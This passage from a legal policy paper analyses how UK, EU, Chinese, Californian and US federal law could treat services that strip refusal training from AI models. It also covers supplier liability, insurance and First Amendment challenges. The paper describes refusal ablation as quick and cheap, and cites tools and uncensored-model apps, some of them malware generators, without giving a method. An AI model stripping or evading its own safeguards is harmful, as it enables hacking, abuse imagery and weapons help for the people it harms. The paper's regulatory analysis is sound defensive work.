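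Both offences have defences for the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people investigating crime. Neither has a general defence for researchers, but the Act lets a minister make regulations that permit chosen organisations to test models. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that this power concerns tests for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, the power exists because developers cannot otherwise tell when their safeguards fail.

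Britain needs this system mainly because section 72 covers possession and adaptation, so a safety team could commit an offence just by keeping a model on its own computers. Under an anti-trafficking rule, the team could work on its own copy without permission.

Websites that store users' uploads commit neither offence if they did not know what a file was and remove it promptly once they find out. A similar rule would suit Hugging Face, which could not be expected to test every model that users post.

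### The EU's two new prohibitions

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to ban similar systems, and the new rules have applied since December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament each added a version of the ban during negotiations. The European Commission had not proposed one.

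The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It applies an intent test and an effect test to companies, and failing either one is enough for a ban. A company may not put such a system on the market if it is intended to produce this material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

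The preamble lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, along with filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The EU now requires minimum safeguards against these two kinds of output, while American law does not. Someone who stripped the refusals from an open-weight image model and put it on the European market with no other protection would probably break the law, whatever their purpose. Abliteration's current service would not break it, because the company says its models produce no images or video.

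The original developer's position is much less certain, because it depends on whether refusal ablation is a "significant technical modification". Ablation takes minutes with a free tool, which suggests it is not significant, but it changes the model's behaviour more than most modifications do. If it is not significant, a developer may have to make its safeguards resist ablation before releasing the weights, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The preamble gives developers some relief, because it makes the duty to correct misuse depend on how they released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. An American drafter who borrows the phrase should define "significant" by the skill, time or money the change takes.

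The European rules distinguish lawful uses more carefully than Minnesota's do. The ban does not cover intimate images made with consent, and the preamble allows medical uses and virtual clothes-fitting. For child sexual abuse material, the preamble states that national law may permit red-teaming to check whether a system complies. The AI Act's usual maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

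### Laws against removing AI labels

China requires AI services to mark what they generate with visible or audible labels and with hidden data in the file. Four government bodies issued the rules in March 2025. The rules took effect on September 1, 2025 (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* reports that nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or provide tools or services for others to do so.

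This rule in China's AI labeling measures is the closest existing equivalent to a ban on removal services. It covers both people who remove a legally required safeguard and people who sell the means to remove it. However, the word "maliciously" gives officials wide discretion, and a seller in an American court would argue that it only serves customers who dislike watermarks. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains that the measures leave penalties to other laws and regulators.

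The Chinese rules also let a provider leave the visible label off content if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. A law on safety removal could let a hosted service relax refusals for a named customer on similar terms.

The ban does not seem to have stopped the trade. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), written nearly ten months after the rules took effect, describes a thriving supply of watermark-removal tools. Some AI companies sell unwatermarked output as a premium product. The article does not establish how large the trade would have been without the ban. But China controls its internet far more tightly than the United States does, so an American legislature should not expect to do better against free tools.

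California regulates changes to AI systems as well as the labels on their output. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which became operative on August 2, 2026, large developers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it is "no longer capable of including a disclosure", it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

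From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly making available a system that fails to add the disclosures. The ban includes free downloads, so it would cover Hugging Face. Large platforms may not knowingly strip the data from what users post, as far as that is technically feasible.

California amended the Act again through SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June. That version shortened the deadline to 72 hours, extended the Act to smaller systems, and limited the duty to revoke to cases where the developer can identify the licensee. It did not require developers to monitor what licensees do. These changes reflect a practical difficulty with open weights, since a developer usually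 doesn't know who has downloaded them.

A similar rule for refusals would require every developer to include a promise like the one in Meta's licence and to act on it, whereas Meta can now choose whether to enforce its own. Developers could no longer release models under the plain MIT licence. But revocation would affect only people who care whether they have a licence. California's Act also penalises developers more heavily than licensees. A developer that breaks it owes $5,000 per violation, counted daily, while a licensee that keeps using the system after revocation faces only an injunction and the other side's legal fees. A law on safety removal should put the heavier penalty on the service that removed the safeguard.

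Congress has considered a federal rule on the same subject, the COPIED Act. Senators Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich introduced the current version, *S. 1396* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in April 2025, and BillTrack50 lists no action since its referral to committee the day it was introduced. An earlier version would have made it unlawful to "knowingly remove, alter, tamper with, or disable" information about where content came from (Mintz, 2024). The current bill applies when someone does this to further an unfair or deceptive act, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1396*. The FTC, state attorneys general and private parties could sue.

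That condition protects a photographer who deletes hidden data to save space. If a law against safety removal had the same condition, it would also protect Abliteration, which does not deceive anyone about whether its models refuse requests.

| Law | Prohibited act | Test | Mental element | Main exemption or defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Letting people access, download or use a nudification tool; promoting one | Capability or use, depending on the reading; marketing for promotion | None stated | Tools that need a user's technical skill | $500,000 per access, download or use |
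| UK section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Intent | Supplier must disprove knowledge | Authorised testing; crime investigation | 5 years in prison |
| UK section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool | Intent | What a reasonable person would conclude | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | 3 years in prison |
| EU AI Act amendment | Marketing or using a system that makes either kind of image | Intent, or effect plus missing safeguards | Foreseeability for sellers, purpose for users | Consent, for intimate images | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
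| China's labelling measures | Removing labels, or supplying the means | Intent | Malice | Unlabelled output on request, with records | Set by other laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | Failing to revoke a licence; hosting systems without disclosures | Effect | Knowledge | Games, film and television without user-generated content | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| COPIED Act (pending) | Removing or disabling provenance data | Intent | Knowledge, and furthering a deceptive or unfair act | Removal for honest reasons | Damages and injunctions |

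### Wording a drafter could borrow

California's phrase "no longer capable of" is the best starting point for describing the alteration, because it covers any technique that has the same result. However, the phrase needs a threshold when applied to refusals, because a model can lose only some of them, whereas a file either contains a disclosure or does not.

Using China's wording on tools and services for others would extend the rule to Heretic and to firms that alter models to order. The drafter should replace "maliciously" with a requirement of knowledge that the tool removes a covered safeguard. The reasonable-person test in section 99 would help against a seller who describes safety removal as security training. Its "all reasonable steps" defence would help hosted services that vet their customers. Minnesota's technical-skill exemption could protect research code, at least for now.

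Minnesota's law has no mental element, such as knowledge or intent, and omitting one from a law against stripping safety training would be a serious mistake. Cao and colleagues found that training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, so under such a law, a company that fine-tuned a model on medical questions could owe $500,000 for each use without knowing that the refusals had weakened.

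### Why a general ban is harder to draft

The bans in Minnesota, Britain and the EU each cover one or two kinds of output that are nearly always harmful. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a tool made to produce them has almost no lawful customers. Removing a model's safety training unlocks help with hacking, biological weapons, fraud and much else at once, and many of the answers are legal to write and read.

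Purpose is harder to prove against a service that removes all refusals. Suppose someone strips every refusal from an image model and sells it, and some customers use it to make child abuse images. Under section 72, the prosecutor must show that the seller adapted the model for that use. The seller will reply that they removed the refusals with no particular image in mind, and a jury might agree. If a legislature wrote a separate offence of this kind for each hazard, a general removal service might break none of them.

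Evidence is also harder to assess. A juror can see whether a picture is a realistic nude of a real person, but only an expert can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate and more helpful than a textbook.

A ban on safety removal would need more kinds of exemption than a ban on tools for intimate images, where most lawful uses depend on consent. A security tester would need a client's permission, a virologist would need a laboratory's approval, and a child-protection charity would need government authorisation. A single check for all of them would be too lax for biological research or too strict for security testing.

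A law that protected only a model's refusals to help with biological weapons and child sexual abuse material would need few exemptions, but it would not cover hacking, the ability that made GLM-5.3 worth altering. To cover hacking, the legislature would have to define the offence as removing a safeguard, as China and California do for the removal of labels. Prosecutors would then not have to prove which crimes the seller expected its customers to commit.

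## Use tests and liability for actual misuse

A legislature could instead leave safety removal lawful and penalize misuse of the altered model. It could punish the user alone, add to a criminal's sentence for using an altered model, or hold the supplier liable for its customers' crimes. Under such a use test, penetration testers and hobbyists would not have to prove anything or apply for an exemption. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules.

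### Punishing the user

Punishing only the user requires almost no new law, since hacking with an altered model is already a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, a person who tries to make a biological weapon can be imprisoned for life, so police can act before anyone dies. But they must first learn of the attempt, and a seller that keeps no record of queries can give them little information.

Gun law shows how a longer sentence might work. Under 18 U.S.C. 924(c), carrying a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime adds at least five years, and at least 30 if the gun has a silencer. The statute originally covered anyone who "uses" a gun. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court read that word to require active use, and Congress then added possession "in furtherance of" the crime. An AI statute should likewise require that the altered model helped the defendant commit the offence.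 Otherwise it would cover a fraudster who used the model only to format a spreadsheet. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than a prior conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. Prosecutors would therefore need the altered copy or a record of the queries.

The case for a longer sentence is weaker when a crime involves an altered model than when it involves a gun. A gun makes a robbery more likely to end in a death, but a phishing email from an altered model does the victim no more harm than one the thief wrote himself. A thief who tricked an unaltered model into writing the same email would also get a shorter sentence than one who used an altered model. Judges can already take the scale of the damage into account, and a longer sentence for the customer does not punish the seller.

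### When a supplier answers for its customers

The Copyright Act contained no rule on when one person is liable for another's infringement, so the Supreme Court borrowed one from patent law in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Betamax case. Under the patent rule, a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce that has substantial lawful uses, even if some buyers infringe a patent with it. Otherwise, patent holders could control trade in things they had not invented.

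The Court voted five to four to apply the same reasoning to the recorder, which only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Some programme makers, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind people recording their shows, and the Court held that recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use. It declined to say how much lawful use would be enough in another case.

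An altered GLM-5.3 passes this test easily because it still writes ordinary software. An AI statute that copied the rule would exempt nearly every removal service, except those whose marketing induced crime. Congress can choose a stricter rule, as it did for lock-breaking tools in section 1201.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned services. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting on their sites. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reasoning as follows:

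1. Knowing that wrongdoers use a service is not enough. The defendant must consciously take part in the wrong and help make it succeed.
2. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other.
3. The companies treated Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever seemed interested. Their failure to remove the group was an omission, and they had no legal duty to act.
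4. The plaintiffs did not connect the companies' help to this attack. Without that connection, they would have had to show assistance so extensive that the companies were in effect aiding every attack by the group.

Abliteration also sells the same product to everyone, so knowing in general that some customers are criminals would not make it an accomplice. The Court reached a similar result in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers.

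*Taamneh* leaves some room for liability when a company sells "such dangerous wares" that supplying a terrorist group could itself amount to aiding an attack. The Court cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a wholesaler kept mailing a small-town doctor more morphine than a legitimate practice could use. A removal service might be in the same position if it watched a customer build ransomware and then sold the customer more capacity. But the wholesaler had sales records that showed what the doctor was buying, while Abliteration promises not to keep queries or answers.

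### Negligence and the seller that keeps no logs

A negligence claim does not require proof that the seller knew about a crime. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that a plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, factual cause, proximate cause (a close enough legal connection) and actual harm. If a patient were injured when ransomware shut down a clinic, and investigators learned that the attacker wrote it with Abliteration's model, the patient would have to prove each of these elements in a negligence claim against Abliteration.

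The patient's best argument is that the company breached its duty of care. Weil expects courts to ask whether a company skipped a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, rather than whether it should have released the model at all. Identity checks are an obvious precaution, and Google already vets customers for its Gemini Cyber model.

Duty and causation are much harder to establish. The law does not usually require a business to protect strangers from its customers, although a court might find a duty where the business itself created the risk. To prove factual cause, the patient must show that the attacker would have failed without Abliteration, but the attacker could have stripped GLM-5.3's safety training himself for about $1,200. On proximate cause, Arnold (2023) warns in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act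 as breaking the chain of responsibility. Courts also often refuse negligence damages to victims who lose only money.

Product liability does not help much. Weil notes that courts usually class software as a service, and that the doctrine does not cover free models or a model fine-tuned for one customer. That would exclude both DeAlignAI and services that alter models to order. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a more favourable ruling, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, on AI makers if the courts see the technology as socially useful.

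Negligent entrustment is a narrower claim against someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed the claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The clerk dealt with the buyer in person, but a hosted service that checks no identities and keeps no record of queries may never have reason to suspect a particular customer. The doctrine therefore gives sellers an incentive to learn as little as possible. A court might also hold that access to a model does not count as a "thing" under the doctrine.

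Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a defendant is wilfully blind if they believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The closest precedent for a service without logs is *In re Aimster* (2003). Aimster encrypted its users' file-sharing and then argued that it could not know what they were copying. Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that "willful blindness is knowledge" and rejected this defence.

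Even so, keeping no logs would probably not be wilful blindness by itself. Many honest businesses delete customer data, and Abliteration's customers have trade secrets to protect. A plaintiff would need more evidence, such as an internal message saying that the company deletes queries so that nobody can subpoena them, or a decision to stop logging after a complaint. She might still lose, because if general knowledge that some customers are criminals does not create liability under *Taamneh* or *Cox*, neither does wilful blindness to that fact. She would have to show that the company suspected a particular customer and deliberately avoided confirming the suspicion.

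### Duties a statute could add

Requiring a service to keep records is simpler than arguing about why they are missing. In 2006, Congress required records for sales of cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. Pharmacies may sell these medicines, but they must check the buyer's identity, limit the quantity and keep a logbook for two years. A removal service could have similar duties, though their effect would depend on what the service supplies.

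| Duty | Hosted access | Alteration to order | Free downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | At sign-up and again later | Once, before delivery | Impossible on an open page |
| Record-keeping | Customers, queries and answers | Customers and models altered | A count of downloads, at best |
| Suspension on notice | Close the account | Refuse further orders | Delete the page; existing copies remain |
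| Incident reporting | Misuse found in its own records | Misuse that others report to it | Misuse that others report to it |
| Insurance | Paid from subscriptions | Paid from fees | No income to pay for it |

Record-keeping matters most because the other duties on a hosted service depend on it. Police can already make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days while they get a warrant, but not queries it has already deleted. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill that would require covered AI agents to keep records of their actions. For altered models, the statute could require the seller to store encrypted queries for six months and disclose them only under a warrant. Businesses with trade secrets would still object, and a leak could be very damaging. These businesses could avoid the risk by using an unaltered model or altering one on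 their own machines.

If sellers must suspend accounts on notice of misuse, most of the useful notices would come from investigators who ask the seller to search its records for matching code, because a victim who finds malware on her network can't tell which account produced it. The statute should let a suspended customer appeal, since a competitor could send false notices.

A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Removal services are far too small to qualify as large frontier developers, so a new statute would have to name them to require the same reports.

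Congress should also authorize fines for sellers who break these duties, even if no one is harmed. If a victim had to prove that a missing identity check caused her loss, she would face the same causation problem as the patient in the ransomware example.

### Liability bills in Congress

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a response to harm caused by developers' agents. Based on that description, a victim could sue Abliteration under the act only if a company that alters someone else's model counts as a developer and the model was acting as an agent. The act would probably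 not cover harm caused by a customer who copied malware out of a chat window and ran it himself.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines developers to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill should measure "substantially" by the modification's effect rather than the computing power used, to avoid the gap in the EU's rule on modifiers.

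National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that deployers, the companies that run a system, may be liable for unauthorised modifications but can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. The word "unauthorised" would exclude models under the MIT licence, as would the similar condition in section 1201. Deployers that removed the safeguards themselves should not have the right to dismissal.

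A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the original developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Everyone in the industry can foresee safety removal, so Z.ai or Meta might remain liable for what a removal service did. Victims could also sue distributors and deployers, but they would prefer to sue the richest defendant. A bill meant to target removal services should define whoever alters a model's weights as the developer of the altered version.

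Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a harsher bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing more liability legislation after winning both chambers in November.

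### What people do with altered models

The most detailed evidence on use comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security firm 10a Labs. The researchers searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that build in, recommend or default to an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 in late 2025.

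These figures are weak evidence of crime. GPT-5 sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The researchers reported no harmless category, so even an ordinary document processor counted as ambiguous. The "malicious" category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards, some of which might be legal to produce. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

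The study also counted published code, not what people did with it. The applications had about 11,600 stars (user bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. One called HYDRAX Advanced Malware Generator GPT had 25. But the search left out private repositories, and criminals have little reason to publish their tools.

Commercial services are even harder to assess. Garcia and colleagues found 77 public projects that use either Venice.ai, which sells access to altered models, or a model that Venice.ai commissioned. They included coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. There is no comparable count for Abliteration's customers. Nobody knows whether one in ten or one in ten thousand of them commits a crime, though that share should affect how heavily the law regulates the company. Mandatory records would at least let a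 regulator find out how common such crimes are.

### Attribution, catastrophe and insurance

A use test burdens lawful users less than any other test, especially if it punishes only the person who commits the crime. It also follows the ordinary principle that people are responsible for harm they cause or knowingly assist. A use test may be enough for password theft and fraud, where the damage is limited and police sometimes catch the offender.

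Liability for actual misuse works badly when nobody can trace the crime to a model. Investigators usually cannot tell from malware what wrote it, and someone who runs altered weights at home leaves no record with any company. NTIA has observed that people harmed by AI systems may not realise that one was involved. Supplier liability would therefore fall mainly on hosted services that keep records, and some customers would move to downloaded weights.

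Damages are also inadequate for a mass-casualty attack. If courts valued each death at $10 million, an attack that killed 10,000 people would produce claims of $100 billion. A service with 5,000 customers paying $20 a month earns $1.2 million a year. It would go bankrupt, and its owners know they can't lose more than the company is worth.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. This would deter Google much more than a startup with few assets. The Supreme Court has also said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages. Arnold would instead make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks with biological and similar weapons, because they have more money and more control. Strict liability would discourage open-weight releases, and Arnold suggests limiting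 it to the largest developers or offering a safe harbour.

Supporters of supplier liability reply that the law can require insurance. In the United States, truckers carrying the most dangerous cargoes need at least $5 million of insurance. An insurer would probably demand identity checks and logs before it covered a removal service, and it could inspect the company more often than a regulator would.

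Insurance works well for moderate losses. Suppose the service with 5,000 customers buys $5 million of cover, and each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer pays all of it. The insurer must charge at least $50,000 a year, about 4% of the company's revenue. For $1 billion of cover with a 0.1% annual chance of a full payout, it must charge at least $1 million a year, which is most of the revenue, and that cover would still pay only a hundredth of the $100 billion. These figures are invented, and insurers have almost no claims history from which to estimate real ones. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* identifies foreseeability and causation as particular difficulties.

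American nuclear operators share larger losses across their industry. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of insurance, and all the operators contribute to a second layer that brings the total to about $16 billion. Removal services are too few and too small to fund anything similar. Congress could make the big AI developers contribute, but Anthropic and OpenAI would then be insuring the customers of a company that removes other developers' safeguards.

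## Free-speech objections

Abliteration would probably challenge any of these statutes under the First Amendment, which bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. A court would first ask whether the statute burdens speech, and then whether it does so because of what the speech says. The answer to the second question largely determines how strong a justification the government needs.

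### Is code speech?

The case law began with encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting the code online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech but said that courts may also consider what the code does.

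In *Corley*, the appeal over the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS, the Second Circuit held that a program does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is written in code. But section 1201 applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer decrypt a film, and the court did not regard that capability as speech. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order against the magazine that had posted the program.

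The Third Circuit recently took a narrower view of First Amendment protection for code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company's files ranged from plain-text documents about gun laws to files ready to load into a printer, and the company did not explain in its complaint what each technical file did. The trial judge had invited it to add the missing facts, but it declined to amend its complaint and lost. The Third Circuit did not decide whether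 New Jersey's law would violate the First Amendment if the files were speech.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while the law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* calls it a new obstacle. Both are fair, because a company can still win protection but must show what its code expresses. In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness.

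### Weights and answers

Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because people don't write them and can't read ideas in 217 gigabytes of numbers. Under the Third Circuit's approach, someone who posts altered weights would have to show an expressive use. Perplexity might be able to, since it removed Chinese censorship from R1 and named the result after the year of American independence. Researchers who share weights so that others can study how refusals work would also have a good argument. DeAlignAI would have a weaker one, because it mainly gives people a model to run. No appeals court appears to have ruled on weights.

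A hosted service sells answers rather than weights, and answers are words, so its free-speech claim is stronger in that respect. The first prominent ruling on chatbot answers, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), went against the company. A mother had sued over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to one of the company's chatbots. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive them. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Three months after the *Garcia* ruling, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes and treated AI-made videos much like any other political speech.

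A court can consider the rights of the people who read a model's answers without deciding whether the model itself speaks. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The readers had a right to receive the mail, whatever rights its foreign senders had. Abliteration's customers could make a similar claim about answers from a Chinese model. *Lamont* also casts doubt on rules that make people identify themselves before they can read something.

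Abliteration might also argue that choosing what a model will discuss is an editorial decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards. Perplexity made a similar choice when it removed only political refusals. A service that removes nearly every refusal applies hardly any standard, and the Court left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are expressive. A drafter should still assume that judges will treat some of a removal service's work as protected speech, because a statute that depends on none of it being protected could fail on appeal.

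### Does the law target content?

Supporters of a ban would say that it regulates what an alteration does. Refusal ablation disables a mechanism in the model, just as DeCSS bypassed the encryption on DVDs, and the seller would violate the law whether or not a customer read any of the model's answers. Having to examine those answers to enforce the law would not by itself make it content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards, the Supreme Court accepted that officials may have to read a sign to apply a neutral rule about its location.

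Opponents would reply that a model refuses by withholding words, and that the law forbids removing refusals because of what the model would say without them. AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* makes this argument about *Garcia*, where it argues the harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said", whereas the law in *Corley* concerned a program's function. It concludes that strict scrutiny would apply.

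The list of hazards is opponents' best evidence that the AI statute discriminates by subject. The statute would protect refusals about nerve agents but not refusals about Tiananmen Square, whereas Section 1201 protects the lock on a film regardless of the film's content. Protecting every refusal would make the statute look more neutral, but American law would then protect Chinese censorship. The list is therefore worth keeping, even though it makes the case harder to win.

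The answer may also differ between hazards. If an altered model connects to hacking tools and breaks into a network itself, the harm comes from what the software does, as it did with DeCSS. If the model explains how to cultivate a pathogen, the harm depends on a person understanding and acting on the explanation. The Supreme Court faced a similar mix of conduct and speech in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbade material support for listed terrorist groups, and the plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law peacefully. The Court accepted that the statute usually regulates conduct, but applied more demanding scrutiny because these plaintiffs would have broken it by communicating. It upheld the ban anyway, partly because the ban covered only speech coordinated with a listed group. Abliteration sells to strangers, so the government could not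 use that reasoning against it.

### Intermediate scrutiny and *Green*

Intermediate scrutiny of laws on conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction under a test with four parts:

1. The government has the constitutional power to pass the law.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial interest.
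3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The law restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

Under later cases, a law satisfies the last part of the test if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It need not be the mildest possible law, despite the test's wording. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that this test applied and upheld a law that would close an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it.

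*Green v. Department of Justice* (2024) is the most useful precedent because the D.C. Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to section 1201 itself. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book about getting past security systems, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device for saving and editing digital video. They argued that the section was overbroad and that its exemption process, held every three years, made people ask permission to speak.

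The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that section 1201 regulates breaking locks and supplying the means to break them. It compared the suppliers to people who sell lock picks for burgling bookshops, who are not engaged in reading. The plaintiffs had suggested that a teacher might need to decrypt a DVD to show her class an extract, but the court replied that she could use an ordinary player and fast-forward. It found that such examples did not come close to showing that the section was mostly unconstitutional. During the litigation, the government conceded that publishing Green's book would not violate the section, which supports an express exemption for research papers.

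An anti-trafficking rule for AI would be easier to defend under the fourth part of *O'Brien* because people could still alter models for themselves, read papers about how to do it and ask an unaltered model about almost anything. But the fast-forward answer is less convincing here, because the teacher could lawfully show the same film, while a security tester may have no other affordable way to get an answer that an ordinary model refuses to give.

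Evidence might be a bigger problem. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court required the government to show that the harms it cites are real and that the law will materially reduce them. Congress can cite demonstrations on Capitol Hill and Anthropic's refusal tests, but investigators have not publicly traced any serious attack to an altered model. Before passing a bill, Congress should hold hearings, commission trials of how much altered models help novices, and record why milder measures would be inadequate. It could compare a ban with a rule that lets hosted services operate if they check customers. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The decision only partly supports a rule requiring customer checks, because states may keep pornography from children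 altogether, while adults may generally read about pathogens.

### Strict scrutiny

If a court decided that the statute targeted content, the government would have to prove that the statute served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but the means would be harder to defend, because a ban on safety removal leaves the seller free to offer a model that never had safety training, even if it gives the same answers. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children partly because the state had left other violent media alone. A removal service would likewise argue that the statute leaves base models, search engines and textbooks alone.

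A service challenging the statute would point to less restrictive alternatives, such as prosecuting customers who commit crimes. The government could reply that prosecution after a biological attack comes too late, but that reply is much weaker for ordinary fraud. If the statute covers both hazards, Congress should add a severability clause so that a court can strike its coverage of one and leave the rest in force.

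### *xAI v. Ellison*

The challenge to HF 1606, Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, is testing many of these arguments. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect.

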